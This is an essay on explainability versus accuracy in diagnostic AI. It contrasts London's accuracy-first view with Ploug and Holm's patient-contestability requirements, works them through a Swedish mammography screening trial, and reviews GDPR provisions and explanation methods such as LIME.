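# Thomas Ploug on explainability and accuracy in medical AI

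## Why would anyone prefer an accurate medical AI that cannot explain itself?

Artificial intelligence systems can diagnose some diseases from scans and health records at least as well as doctors, but often nobody can say how a system reached a particular diagnosis. Philosophers and clinicians disagree about how much this matters. Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that doctors should care first about whether a system has proved accurate, and that insisting on explanations in general can lead to deaths. Thomas Ploug, a philosopher at Aalborg University in Denmark, holds that a medical AI must be explainable, but only as much as patients need to contest its diagnoses. He thinks hospitals can meet that demand without losing any accuracy.

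Ploug directs Aalborg University's Centre for AI Ethics, Law, and Policy, and he sat on Denmark's National Council of Ethics from 2010 to 2016. The university lists informed consent, nudging in health care and patients' trust among his other subjects. He has written most of his work on explainability with Søren Holm, an ethicist at the universities of Manchester and Oslo, so the view is a joint one. In *CONTESTABLE (AI)*, a magazine profile of his research project on the subject, Ploug explains the motive by saying that explanations of AI decisions are very hard to produce, so "maybe we should change the perspective" and understand the right to an explanation in light of the right to contest a decision.

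### How a diagnostic system becomes a black box

Many of the systems in dispute use deep learning. Engineers set up a network of simple computing units, called nodes, in many layers, and train it on cases that people have already classified, instead of writing down what they know about a disease. The cases might be photographs of retinas, each labeled for whether the patient has diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage. Numbers called weights set how strongly each node's signal counts in the next layer. When the network's output differs from the label, the training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the error. After enough cases, sometimes millions, the weights make up a mathematical model that maps a photograph to a diagnosis.

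The engineers then try the model on a second set of labelled cases and count its true and false positives and negatives. Suppose the set includes 100 patients with the disease and 900 without it, and the model flags 90 of the sick and 45 of the healthy. Its sensitivity, the share of sick patients it catches, is 90%. Its specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears, is 95%. Even so, a third of its 135 alarms are false. "Accuracy" in this debate is shorthand for all of these figures.

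A medical AI is a black box if people cannot follow its path from input to output even when they know its design, so they cannot tell why it flagged a particular patient. Ploug and Holm (2025) point out in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* that once engineers lock a trained model, the same input always produces the same output, and they could in principle write out every weight and signal that led to it. That explanation would be complete but almost always useless, because there are too many numbers and many of them correspond to things people have no word for, such as a certain texture of pixels in one part of an X-ray.

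London thinks a more serious limitation is that a deep learning model captures regularities in its data, which need not match causes. One system for predicting hospital readmission associated a negative cocaine test with a higher risk. A doctor who learns this still does not know what the negative test indicates or how to keep the patient from coming back.

### London's case for accuracy

Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI has to be explainable. They found no consensus and no trend towards one. London came up repeatedly as the leading figure on one side. The leading figure on the other was Luciano Floridi, a philosopher who would add a principle of explainability to the four traditional principles of medical ethics.

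London grants that the demand for explanation has some appeal. People expect experts to give reasons, and in some fields the experts can. Structural engineers know the properties of their materials and can simulate the stresses on a bridge with useful accuracy, so they can explain a design decision to outsiders, who can then judge it and hold them to account. This works because engineers know the relevant causes fairly completely, and London denies that doctors do. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism remains uncertain. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval for any use, and half of those that reach large late-stage (phase III) trials fail there, although researchers had some theory of why they should work.

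A convincing theory can also do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less aggressive operations because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. A series of clinical trials eventually showed that this theory was false. A mistaken theory of drug action led oncologists to treat end-stage breast cancer with high-dose chemotherapy and a bone marrow transplant, which hurt patients and used up scarce resources. In both cases, a doctor could have given the patient a fluent but wrong explanation of the treatment.

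Doctors' reasoning can be opaque too. Patients in a clinic often differ from trial participants in age, sex, ethnicity or other illnesses, and doctors use their judgement to allow for this. Often nobody can tell what information went into that judgement, or whether an equally qualified colleague would have reached the same one. London regards this as a black box inside the clinician's head. An AI program even has one advantage, since engineers can measure its error rate and improve it much more easily than anyone can do this for a doctor's intuition.

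London concludes that choosing a less accurate system exposes patients to missed diseases and needless further tests. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless there is firm reason to expect some compensating benefit to patients. He is attacking a general rule, and his argument covers fields where causal knowledge is missing. He does not argue that explanations are worthless, or that a hospital should never choose the more explainable of two systems. Where causal knowledge is solid, he accepts that explanations can support a claim to reliability.

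The comparison with drugs is probably the most contested step. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* proposes radiography machines as a better parallel, because only specialists may operate them, and those specialists must know something of their inner workings to control the ways they can fail. Blackman and Veerapen quote another objection from the literature, that the results of a drug trial often carry over to other hospitals while those of an AI trial may not. One system for detecting diabetic retinopathy surpassed expert ophthalmologists during training, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand produced many images that it could not grade. Blackman and Veerapen answer that doctors can detect such weaknesses by looking at how developers trained and tested a system. That seems right, since explaining each diagnosis would not have improved the lighting, but a good accuracy figure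 from one place is still weaker evidence about an AI system than a good trial is about a drug.

### The asthma example

Both sides keep returning to a case about pneumonia. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), describe a project from the mid-1990s that aimed to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks, the family of models to which deep learning belongs, predicted best. On one set of data they scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature of the patient a single weight. (The score is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.)

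The researchers had also trained a less accurate system that produced readable rules. One of its rules was that asthma lowered a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used this pattern to decide admissions would have sent asthmatics home without the care that had kept them alive.

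The researchers presumed that the neural networks had picked up the same pattern. They knew several ways to fix this, such as retraining the networks without asthmatics, but they worried that they could not find out what else needed fixing. Perhaps pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive care, and the networks now treated pregnancy as protective. So the team gave up the networks and used logistic regression, where anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it. Caruana and colleagues conclude that people have to be able to read a model to catch errors nobody thought to look for.

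London argues instead that the asthma pattern is an error only if the model is meant to estimate how much danger patients would be in without treatment, which data from treated patients cannot show for any patient. If the model is meant to predict who will die given standard care, it is correct. With fuller records of who received which treatment, even a simple system would have learned that asthmatics are at high risk outside intensive care. London attributes the problem to a mismatch between the data and the question, and recommends using a model only for decisions it has been tested for. London adds that readable models are also risky, because people are tempted to treat a plausible association as a cause.

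The two sides now nearly agree on what the problem was. Caruana (2022), in a set of lecture slides titled *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, describes the original model as correct for actuarial use but in need of repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. They still disagree about how anyone would notice the mismatch. A test on a second set of patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed it, since the asthmatics in that set had gone to intensive care too. Careful thought about the data might have exposed it, and so might a clinical trial, but the 1990s team was planning a trial and considered the networks too risky to include. Caruana seems to have the stronger argument on this point, because reading the rule put no patient in danger.

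London also presents the case as one where researchers accepted lower accuracy for transparency. That is true of the decision in the 1990s, but the 2015 paper had a different outcome. Caruana and colleagues tried a newer kind of model that adds up a separate curve for each feature of the patient, plus a few terms for pairs of features, so that a doctor can inspect any curve and redraw it. On records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, it scored 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the best of the less readable models tested. The comparison included no neural network, but the earlier networks had beaten logistic regression on these data by only about 0.02, so the readable model lost very little accuracy, if any. It also revealed two suspicious patterns that the original project had missed: chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk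 of death.

### What London asks for in place of explanation

London also complains that the meaning of "interpretability", his usual word in this part of the argument, is unclear. Drawing on the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, he considers two meanings. The first is that someone can rationalise a decision after the fact. People do this all the time, and their stories need not reveal why they decided as they did. Engineers can produce similar stories for AI systems. If such stories are enough, then doctors and black boxes both count as interpretable, and nobody has grounds for accepting lower accuracy. The second meaning is simulatability, which requires that a person could take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. Deep learning systems fail this test, but so do sufficiently complex linear models and lists of rules, as well as most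 human decisions. London doubts that stepping through a model would add enough reliability to make up for a loss of accuracy.

The curve-based pneumonia model does not fit neatly into this scheme. Its curves are the model itself, not an explanation added afterwards, and a doctor can spot a suspicious curve without working through the whole calculation. Caruana and colleagues also built a related model for hospital readmissions. It had more than 4,000 terms, which made it impractical to work through by hand, but they could still list the terms that had raised a particular patient's predicted risk. London's dilemma is therefore a stronger objection to people who want deep learning systems to be interpretable than to those who would build a different kind of model from the start.

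His own proposal resembles how regulators treat drugs. Just as a drug has approved uses, an AI system should have designated tasks for which its accuracy has been demonstrated, and other uses should be discouraged. Developers should test it on several data sets that reflect the variety of real patients and look for the conditions under which it fails. Before routine use, researchers should compare it with standard care in a prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time and measures clinically important outcomes. Hospitals should then keep auditing it as circumstances change.

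Many systems would fail these conditions. *Tech ethicist on why healthcare isn’t ready for ambitious AI overhaul* (Seattle University, 2024) reports that London made the point again at a conference in June 2024. His example was an algorithm from the medical records company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, but years after its release, an independent study found that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised false alarms about many who never developed it.

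### Whether doctors will act on the output

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, accept much of this. They grant that doctors rely on treatments they do not understand, and they do not ask hospitals to reject black boxes. Their main objection is that London is too quick to assume that accurate outputs make patients healthier. A correct diagnosis helps only if someone acts on it, usually a doctor, who is free to ignore it.

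Doctors may well ignore an accurate AI that cannot explain itself. Psychologists call people's tendency to reject an algorithm's advice, even after watching it perform well, "algorithm aversion". According to research cited by Hatherley and colleagues, it is most common among experts in the relevant field, people who have seen the algorithm make even a minor mistake, and users who find the algorithm opaque. This aversion could make a less accurate system more useful in practice. Suppose, using invented numbers, that doctors on their own get 80 diagnoses in 100 right, a black box gets 92 and an interpretable system 88. If doctors follow the black box half the time, regardless of the case, and otherwise trust themselves, they get 86 right. If they follow the interpretable system nine times in ten, they get about 87.

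With slightly different numbers, the black box would be the better choice, and explanations do not always improve how doctors use a system. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* reports that practitioners may place unwarranted confidence in models whose explainability is highlighted, and seem to become worse at catching the models' major errors. An interpretable system could therefore stop doctors from ignoring good advice while making them more likely to follow bad advice.

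Hatherley and colleagues also argue from what clinicians want. In one study, some pathologists wanted an AI system to be as accurate as possible, while others wanted it only to point out suspicious regions for them to examine and did not much mind if it was imprecise. If clinicians avoid systems they cannot understand, patients gain nothing from those systems' accuracy. The three philosophers think this gives designers a reason to build interpretable systems, even if the clinicians' preference is itself a prejudice. The argument is sound for now, but clinicians' preferences could change as they grow used to working with black boxes. Hatherley and colleagues also mention that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, particularly for structured data like those in the pneumonia study.

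They turn London's phrase against him, suggesting that preferring accurate black boxes may also be a lethal prejudice. But their evidence comes from studies of how people respond to algorithms, and they cite no trial in which patients fared better with the less accurate system. London's own standard, a prospective trial that measures patients' health, could settle the matter because the results would reflect how doctors use the output. If patients fared better with the interpretable system, it would have the compensating benefit London asks for and he would have no reason to object to it, so the two positions are closer than the accusations suggest.

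The view London attacks and the reply to London both largely concern whether doctors may responsibly act on advice that comes without reasons, and whether they will. Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, start from the patient. They ask what patients would need to know to contest a diagnosis effectively, and they base the demand for this information on patients' rights to privacy and to protect themselves against harm and discrimination. Patients keep these rights even when a system outperforms doctors, because it will still misdiagnose some people. In the retina example, 45 healthy patients receive a false alarm. A specificity of 95% may be a good reason for a hospital to buy the system, but none of those 45 patients could tell from that figure that their own diagnosis was mistaken, or on what grounds to challenge it.

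## What must a patient be told in order to contest an AI diagnosis?

Ploug and Holm take the idea of contesting a decision from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer makes certain decisions about them, and its Article 22 gives them a right to contest such decisions. Neither provision specifies how much a hospital must explain. The hospital could say only that a machine reached the diagnosis from health data, or try to show why the diagnosis was scientifically the best explanation of every sign and symptom. Ploug and Holm read the two provisions together and settle on a standard between these extremes, under which an explanation is good enough if it enables the patient to contest the diagnosis effectively.

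Ploug and Holm argue that a bare right to contest is empty, because merely saying "I disagree" does not help a patient. Patients need to be able to point to a possible mistake, such as an outdated test result in their records. The information they need depends on whether they are protecting their privacy or guarding against discrimination or harm.

The EU's highest court has since read the law in much the same way. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The judges held that the main purpose of explaining a fully automated decision is to let the person respond to and contest it. They said a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not suffice, because neither is concise and intelligible. They suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would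 have changed the result.

Other researchers use similar ideas, but with expert users in mind. Supporters of "contestability by design" want developers to build tools that let professionals challenge a system as they work, for example by tracing a summary figure back to the data behind it. That improves a system before it reaches patients but does not settle what a patient may ask afterwards. The computer scientist Andreas Holzinger and colleagues proposed "causability", the extent to which an explanation gives an expert user a causal understanding of a system's output. It requires a causal model that the expert can follow, and London thinks medicine often lacks the knowledge to build one. Ploug and Holm's approach avoids this problem, since a patient can spot an outdated record without knowing what causes the disease.

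### Thirteen requirements and one mammogram

Ploug and Holm think patients should be able to contest four aspects of an AI diagnosis. The first is the personal data it used, which may be sensitive, incomplete or wrong. The second is bias. They cite an algorithm, widely used in American health care, that was biased against black patients; correcting it would have raised their share of the places in an extra-care programme from 17.7% to 46.5%. The third is the system's performance. The fourth is the division of labour between the system and the staff, because doctors may rely on a system too much or lose their own skills. Ploug and Holm derive thirteen pieces of information from these aspects that patients need in order to contest a diagnosis.

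A Swedish trial of breast screening shows how many of these a hospital could supply today. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening supported by an AI system called Transpara, which first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* that screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it. (The rest came to light between screenings or within two years.) Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. This is the kind of prospective comparison with standard care that London asks for.

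Suppose one woman's mammogram scored 10 and the radiologists recalled her for further examination. Most of the details about her case come from an earlier report on the same trial, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening…* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) describes how the developers trained the system.

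| No. | Dimension | What the patient may ask | Answer for the recalled woman | Is the answer public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data | What types of personal data did the system use? | Mammograms, normally two views of each breast | Yes, in Hernström and colleagues |
| 2 | Data | Where did the data come from? | Her screening visit, on one manufacturer's machine | Yes, in Hernström and colleagues |
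| 3 | Bias | What data did the developers train the system on? | Over 200,000 mammograms, including over 10,000 biopsy-proven cancers; the details are proprietary | Partly, in Lehnen and colleagues |
| 4 | Bias | Who labelled the training data? | Biopsies confirmed the cancers; nothing on who labelled the other images | Partly, in Lehnen and colleagues |
| 5 | Bias | What kinds of bias did anyone test for? | Detection improved across ages and breast densities; no results by ethnicity | Partly, in Gommers and colleagues |
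| 6 | Performance | How well does the system perform? | With radiologists, it had a sensitivity of 80.5% and a specificity of 98.5% | Yes, in Gommers and colleagues |
| 7 | Performance | How did anyone measure that? | A randomised trial with two years of follow-up | Yes, in Gommers and colleagues |
| 8 | Performance | What were the key inputs behind the result? | The system marks suspicious areas and scores each one; only the hospital can show her own | Only in general, in Hernström and colleagues |
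| 9 | Performance | What are the alternatives, and how probable are they? | No alternative diagnoses or probabilities | No |
| 10 | Performance | What would lead to a reconsideration? | Further examination follows a recall; nothing on what would have changed her score | Partly, in Hernström and colleagues |
| 11 | Division of labour | What did the AI do? | It scored her images, assigned them to two radiologists and marked suspicious areas | Yes, in Hernström and colleagues |
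| 12 | Division of labour | What did people do? | Radiologists read the images and decided to recall her | Yes, except for their names, in Hernström and colleagues |
| 13 | Division of labour | Who is responsible for the decision? | Radiologists had the final say; nothing on legal responsibility | No |

The public answers give a good account of how the system works in general but a poor one of why it flagged this woman. Ploug and Holm say that it makes little sense to contest a diagnosis merely because a system might perform poorly, which is why they add requirements 8 to 10. The published research mostly leaves those lines blank. The hospital could fill in line 8 by showing her the marks on her own images, which show where the system found something suspicious but not what made it suspicious. In one published example, the system had circled a small spiky mass that turned out to be a 5-millimetre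 cancer.

Line 9 fits screening badly because Ploug and Holm's wording implies that the alternatives are less probable than the diagnosis, whereas most recalls are false alarms. Of the 1,110 women whom radiologists recalled in the AI group, 338 had cancer. It may be most useful to tell the woman in the example that about seven in ten of those women did not have cancer.

The answers on bias would not satisfy a determined patient either. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* gives a much larger figure for the data, more than a million mammograms for training, validation and testing together. Both figures may be right, but a woman could not learn from either whether the developers included enough patients like her. The Swedish researchers did not record ethnicity, because clinics there do not routinely collect it, although up to 35% of the women eligible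 for screening had an immigrant background. A hospital with a newer version could tell her more, since Innolitics (2024), summarising the evidence behind US clearance of version 2.1.0, reports that performance did not vary by ethnicity or age.

A recall at least leads to more tests, but a woman with a missed cancer gets an all-clear, and nothing prompts her to contest it. The published rates imply that screening missed a cancer in about 82 women in the AI group, compared with about 93 in the other group. The system provided no marks for scores of 1 to 7, so line 8 would be almost empty for many of those in the AI group. Lines 11 and 12 would be more useful, because they would tell such a woman that only one radiologist had read her mammogram, as happened with about nine in ten examinations in the AI group. She could then ask for another reading. The hospital could fairly reply that the new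 arrangement finds more cancers overall, but that would not show that a second radiologist would have missed hers.

### What hospitals owe their patients

Ploug and Holm require in every case only that patients be told when a doctor has used advice from an AI system. Hospitals do not have to give everyone all thirteen answers, since Ploug and Holm expect most patients to be satisfied with their doctor's explanation. The other information is due when a patient contests the advice, so developers and hospitals need to have it ready. Hospitals also need to train staff to pass it on and to help patients work out whether they have a case. Ploug and Holm accept that this costs money, but they say it does not reduce accuracy. Holm's lecture slides, *AI in medicine*, set a slightly higher minimum: patients should know how AI was involved, and there should be transparency about the data it used.

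The Swedish trial did not meet even the basic duty. Invitation letters described the study, and 172 of 106,106 women opted out, but the researchers did not tell the others whether AI had analysed their images. This is normal in a trial, where knowing could affect how people behave, but that reason would not apply to a routine screening programme.

Ploug and Holm also want patients to be able to contest diagnoses that doctors make alone. They agree with London that doctors are arguably black boxes, and they see no reason to hold AI to a higher standard. The questions about a doctor's diagnosis would have to differ, since it makes no sense to ask for a doctor's training data, but they leave that list for others to write. *Right to Contest AI Diagnostics* (Ploug and Holm, 2021) sets four conditions for a right to contest AI decisions. The right must be an application of a general right to contest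 medical decisions, rest on moral values, protect patients' rights effectively and be proportionate to the burdens it places on other people. The same chapter lists fourteen informational requirements instead of thirteen.

### Second opinions and refusal

An informed challenge still needs someone to judge it, and the 2020 paper does not settle who that should be. In *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, Ploug and Holm (2023) propose a right to an independent assessment, which the health service would have a duty to provide. They argue that AI diagnoses in particular call for this right because doctors can explain their reasoning and adapt the explanation to the patient, while AI systems will probably surpass doctors at diagnosis long before they can do this. Doctors may also come to depend on AI advice and lose the ability to check it. Finally, a locked model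 will repeat its mistake if given the same images, whereas a doctor who looks again may notice the error.

The claim about doctors' explanations conflicts with their earlier work. In 2020 they wrote that nobody can fully replicate a doctor's reasoning, and that only its key factors can be reconstructed. In 2023 they wrote that a doctor can make all the premises explicit and replicate the reasoning step by step. The earlier view seems more plausible, because much clinical judgement is tacit. But the argument about repeated mistakes, probably the strongest of their reasons, does not depend on which view is right.

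The second opinion could come from another AI system instead of a doctor. If AI systems come to outperform doctors, and doctors get used to following them, a doctor's opinion may be less accurate, less independent and more expensive than another system's. But Ploug and Holm also think that a doctor's opinion may be more transparent and that patients may trust a doctor more. They suggest letting patients choose, although they think it may turn out that hospitals should offer only an AI opinion.

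The other system would have to be substantially independent of the first, but they don't specify what that means. Two models trained on similar mammograms might well miss the same cancers. Lehnen and colleagues used Transpara alongside two radiologists in Germany. Of the 115 cancers found, the software alone caught 10, while the radiologists caught 13 that it had missed, including four triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type. These are small numbers, but radiologists seem to be a useful check on this system. A hospital should not assume the same of a second AI system until someone has tested the two together.

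In the same paper, Ploug and Holm argue that patients should have a right to be offered an AI diagnosis that no doctor can reconstruct, if it is likely to lead to a better outcome. They think the thirteen answers and a second opinion would protect such patients well enough. London similarly would let hospitals use an accurate black box.

Ploug and Holm defended a right to refuse AI in another paper from 2020. Patients could insist that doctors alone make the diagnosis and plan the treatment, but they could not demand equipment free of AI. The paper justifies this right mainly on political grounds, arguing that people should be able to act on reasonable concerns about the role of AI in future society. Ploug and Holm now consider refusal a worse protection against misdiagnosis than a second opinion, because it does nothing to correct the system's error and deprives the patient of the system's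 benefits. As those benefits grow, fewer people will be willing to refuse AI.

In 2025 Ploug, Holm and three colleagues brought several of these ideas together in a commentary in the *Journal of the Royal Society of Medicine*. According to the Royal Society of Medicine's press release *The need for patient rights in AI-driven healthcare*, they call for rights to request an explanation, to give or withdraw consent, to seek a second opinion, and to refuse diagnosis or screening that uses publicly available data without consent. The last right would presumably let people refuse to have a health service look for signs of illness in their social media posts. The commentary criticises the EU's AI Act, which regulates systems according to their risk. They think this approach neglects differences in how patients weigh accuracy, bias and the role of AI in their care.

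### How far the law goes

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions "based solely on automated processing", and in most hospitals a doctor still makes the diagnosis. Van Kolfschooten (2024), in *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right not to be subject to…*, explains that a decision falls outside the article only if the doctor's involvement is meaningful. Approving whatever the system suggests might not be enough. In a 2023 case, the Court of Justice treated a credit score as a decision in its own right, partly because banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

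The Swedish radiologists were much more independent than those banks. They were told to recall women in the system's extra-high-risk group unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, yet they recalled only 38.9% of those women. A recalled woman would therefore struggle to argue that the software had made the decision. The software did determine how many radiologists would read each mammogram, but she would have to show that this affected her significantly. Article 22 has another gap, because it spells out the right to contest only for decisions that rest on a contract or on explicit consent. If national law authorises the decision, that law must provide suitable safeguards, but the article does not list them.

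The AI Act does not fill these gaps. Its Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, but van Kolfschooten noted in August 2024 that it excludes decisions made with AI medical devices.

Ploug can reply that his argument does not depend on the GDPR. A misdiagnosis is just as harmful if a doctor has approved it, and the 2021 chapter bases the right to contest on moral values. That is a good reply, but it makes the thirteen requirements mostly a proposal for new law when AI only advises doctors. In 2020, Ploug and Holm presented them as partly an account of what explainability means in existing law.

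### Patients who cannot use their rights

Many of the people who most need protection cannot contest an AI diagnosis. Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, mentions unconscious patients, children, people with delirium or cognitive impairment, and emergencies in which a discussion could delay treatment. Patients with little digital literacy may have the same formal rights as others but be less able to use them. Van Kolfschooten adds that patients depend on their doctors and often have little real choice about how a hospital uses their data.

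Ploug and Holm have a partial answer. The rights they propose are meant to supplement risk-based regulation, which protects patients who never complain. The duty to keep thirteen answers ready could also help those patients, because a developer who has to disclose its tests for bias has a reason to carry them out. For emergencies, Ploug and Holm say only that AI second opinions would need a different procedure from the current one. A hospital could run a second system without waiting for a request. That would protect an unconscious patient, but as a safety rule for the hospital rather than a right the patient exercises.

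Refusal raises a more practical problem. Yu and van Kolfschooten both point out that it is of little use without a reasonable alternative. Women who opted out of the Swedish trial had one, because two radiologists read their mammograms in the usual way. A programme that adopted AI to cope with a shortage of radiologists would have to keep that option open. The extra work would be trivial if only 0.2% of women used it, as in the trial, but more might refuse if they knew that AI would analyse their own images. The women who opted out of the trial were declining to take part in a study, in which half the participants would not have had AI support anyway.

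## Does Ploug's requirement cost accuracy, and can it be met?

London objects to rules that make hospitals give up accurate systems. Ploug and Holm replied in 2020 that requiring contestability would not do this. Simulatability would exclude deep learning, because nobody can step through that many calculations. Contestability requires much less information, namely how developers built the system and the key indicators behind a diagnosis. Supplying this costs money, as would any form of transparency, but Ploug and Holm say the expense does not make the system less accurate.

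Ten of the thirteen requirements clearly fit this claim. Requirements 1 to 7 are about the patient's data and how developers trained and tested the system, and 11 to 13 are about who or what made the decision. Developers and hospitals can meet all ten without knowing how the model works internally. In the mammogram example, a simpler model would not have filled the gaps in the answers about bias.

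The claim therefore depends on requirements 8 to 10, which concern the key inputs to one patient's result, the alternatives to it, and what would lead to its reconsideration. Ploug and Holm mention only number 8 when they argue that meeting the requirements would not reduce accuracy. Number 9 sometimes takes no extra work, because many systems already give each possible disease a probability. A system trained only to tell cancer from no cancer doesn't do this, and developers would need new data to add other diseases. Number 10 could mean only that doctors will look again when new test results arrive. If it means identifying a change in the patient's data that would alter the diagnosis, staff could change the data and run the system again.

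Requirement 8 is harder to meet with a black box. Developers could instead build a readable model, which might be less accurate. Or they could keep the black box and add a post hoc explanation, a simplified account that a separate method produces afterwards. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, recommend the second option because it lets developers make the model as complex as the task requires. So meeting requirement 8 need not reduce accuracy, if a post hoc explanation is good enough for the patient.

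### Are readable models less accurate?

Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, repeats the common view that demands for transparency can push developers towards simpler and less accurate models. Blackman and Veerapen support this view with an argument from mathematical optimisation. Explainable algorithms are a subset of all the algorithms that could do a task, so the best explainable one can't perform better than the best one overall. They conclude that a demand for explainability has a "non-negative performance cost".

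That is true, but the cost could be zero. The argument also compares the best algorithms that could exist, whereas developers have to choose among those they can find with limited data. The readable pneumonia model lost little accuracy, if any. Ribeiro and colleagues doubt that readable models can do as well on images and text, where an accurate model has to be more complex than a person can follow. The conflict is probably smaller for health records than for images, though I wouldn't extend this to every kind of scan.

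### The charge of a double standard

Patients rarely ask a doctor for this much information, but Ploug and Holm argue that the requirements don't hold AI to a higher standard, because doctors must be contestable too, though by different information. Their argument is stronger than they make it. Doctors can usually say which findings mattered, what else they considered and what would change their minds, which are the hardest things to find out from a black box. But a hospital can state an AI system's sensitivity and specificity, and few patients could find out their doctor's.

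Blackman and Veerapen support the charge by pointing to illnesses with no known cause and to diagnoses by exclusion, which doctors reach by ruling out everything else. They cite an estimate that up to two-thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one symptom, yet this has not raised concern in the literature about whether these patients can give informed consent. This is a good reply to anyone who insists on knowing mechanisms, but a weaker one to Ploug and Holm, because patients can contest a diagnosis by exclusion fairly easily. The doctor can list the other diseases and the tests that ruled them out.

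### What puzzles the patient

In *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, Ploug and Holm ask whether current explanation methods tell patients what they want to know. They start from a 1962 paper by the philosopher John Passmore, who held that an explanation has to supply the knowledge the questioner lacks. If an adult asks why Jones died, "All men are mortal" explains nothing, because the adult already knew that. Similarly, if a patient asks why a scan required a contrast agent, a doctor might correctly describe how it reflects sound waves, when the patient may have wanted to know whether the doctor suspects a particular disease.

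According to Ploug and Holm, patients who want more than the doctor's word may ask why the doctor thinks they have X, what the AI advised, why the doctor followed that advice, or whether the system is racially biased. A patient might say that a neighbour with the same symptoms was diagnosed with Y. Patients may also ask who developed the system and whether there are conflicts of interest, which the thirteen requirements do not cover.

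Ploug and Holm trace such questions to three kinds of puzzlement:

- **Certainty.** A patient facing a serious decision wants to know how well founded the diagnosis is. The doctor has to explain how accurate the AI's advice is and why they relied on it or rejected it.
- **Surprise.** A patient who expected something else needs a contrastive explanation, which says why the evidence points to this diagnosis and not that one.
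- **Suspicion.** A patient who thinks something has gone wrong may want to contest the diagnosis, and the doctor has to find out what the worry is before answering it.

They think AI is especially weak at contrastive explanation. Doctors look for the diagnosis that best explains the symptoms, so they have to compare it with others, while most AI systems go from data to a classification without any explicit comparison. In line with this picture of doctors, *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025) found that experts often explained a case by both pointing to its typical features and ruling out other diagnoses.

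### How the explanation methods work

Ploug and Holm describe LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) as probably the most used method. It imitates a black box in the neighbourhood of one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, illustrate it with a patient whom a model has diagnosed with flu. In a case like this, the program makes many copies of the patient's record, removes some symptoms from each at random, and runs the black box on every copy. It then looks for a simple model, *g*, that gives each symptom a weight and makes this sum as small as possible:

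$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2$$

Here *f(z)* is the black box's output for an altered copy *z*, and *z′* records which symptoms remain in it. The factor *π* makes copies count more if they closely resemble the real patient, *x*. The program also limits how many symptoms can have a weight, to keep the result readable. In the flu example, sneezing and headache count towards the diagnosis, and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

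A list of weights cannot directly show that two symptoms matter only in combination, although Ploug and Holm write that LIME covers such interactions. If the black box's output varies erratically even among very similar patients, there may be no simple list that describes it accurately. For images, LIME hides patches instead of symptoms, so it cannot explain a result that depends on the tint of the whole picture.

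Relevance propagation works only on neural networks. It works back from the output through the layers, scoring how much each input contributed compared with a neutral state of the network. Ploug and Holm consider these scores relatively accurate, but the scores may not correspond to anything a person can name. Heat maps colour the areas of an image that most influenced the result. Like the marks on the recalled woman's mammogram, they show where the important feature is but not what it is, so a doctor may guess wrongly what the system responded to. The doctor then has to simplify the explanation again for the patient.

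### Are these explanations only general?

Ploug and Holm also claim that the methods explain how a system generally recognises X, not why it gave a particular output. This is wrong about LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues designed to explain individual predictions. The "L" stands for "local", and the flu example concerns one patient. Heat maps also concern individual images.

Their complaint about contrast is more accurate, because LIME explains each class separately when a model chooses among several. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a picture that a network rated as 32% likely to be an electric guitar, 24% an acoustic guitar and 21% a Labrador. The explanation for "electric guitar" highlights the fretboard, but the reader has to compare it with the explanation for "acoustic guitar" to guess why the network rated one as more likely than the other. This limit does not seem fundamental,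 since a programmer could apply the same method to the difference between two diagnoses' probabilities to show what favoured one over the other.

### Does the 2025 paper undercut requirement 8?

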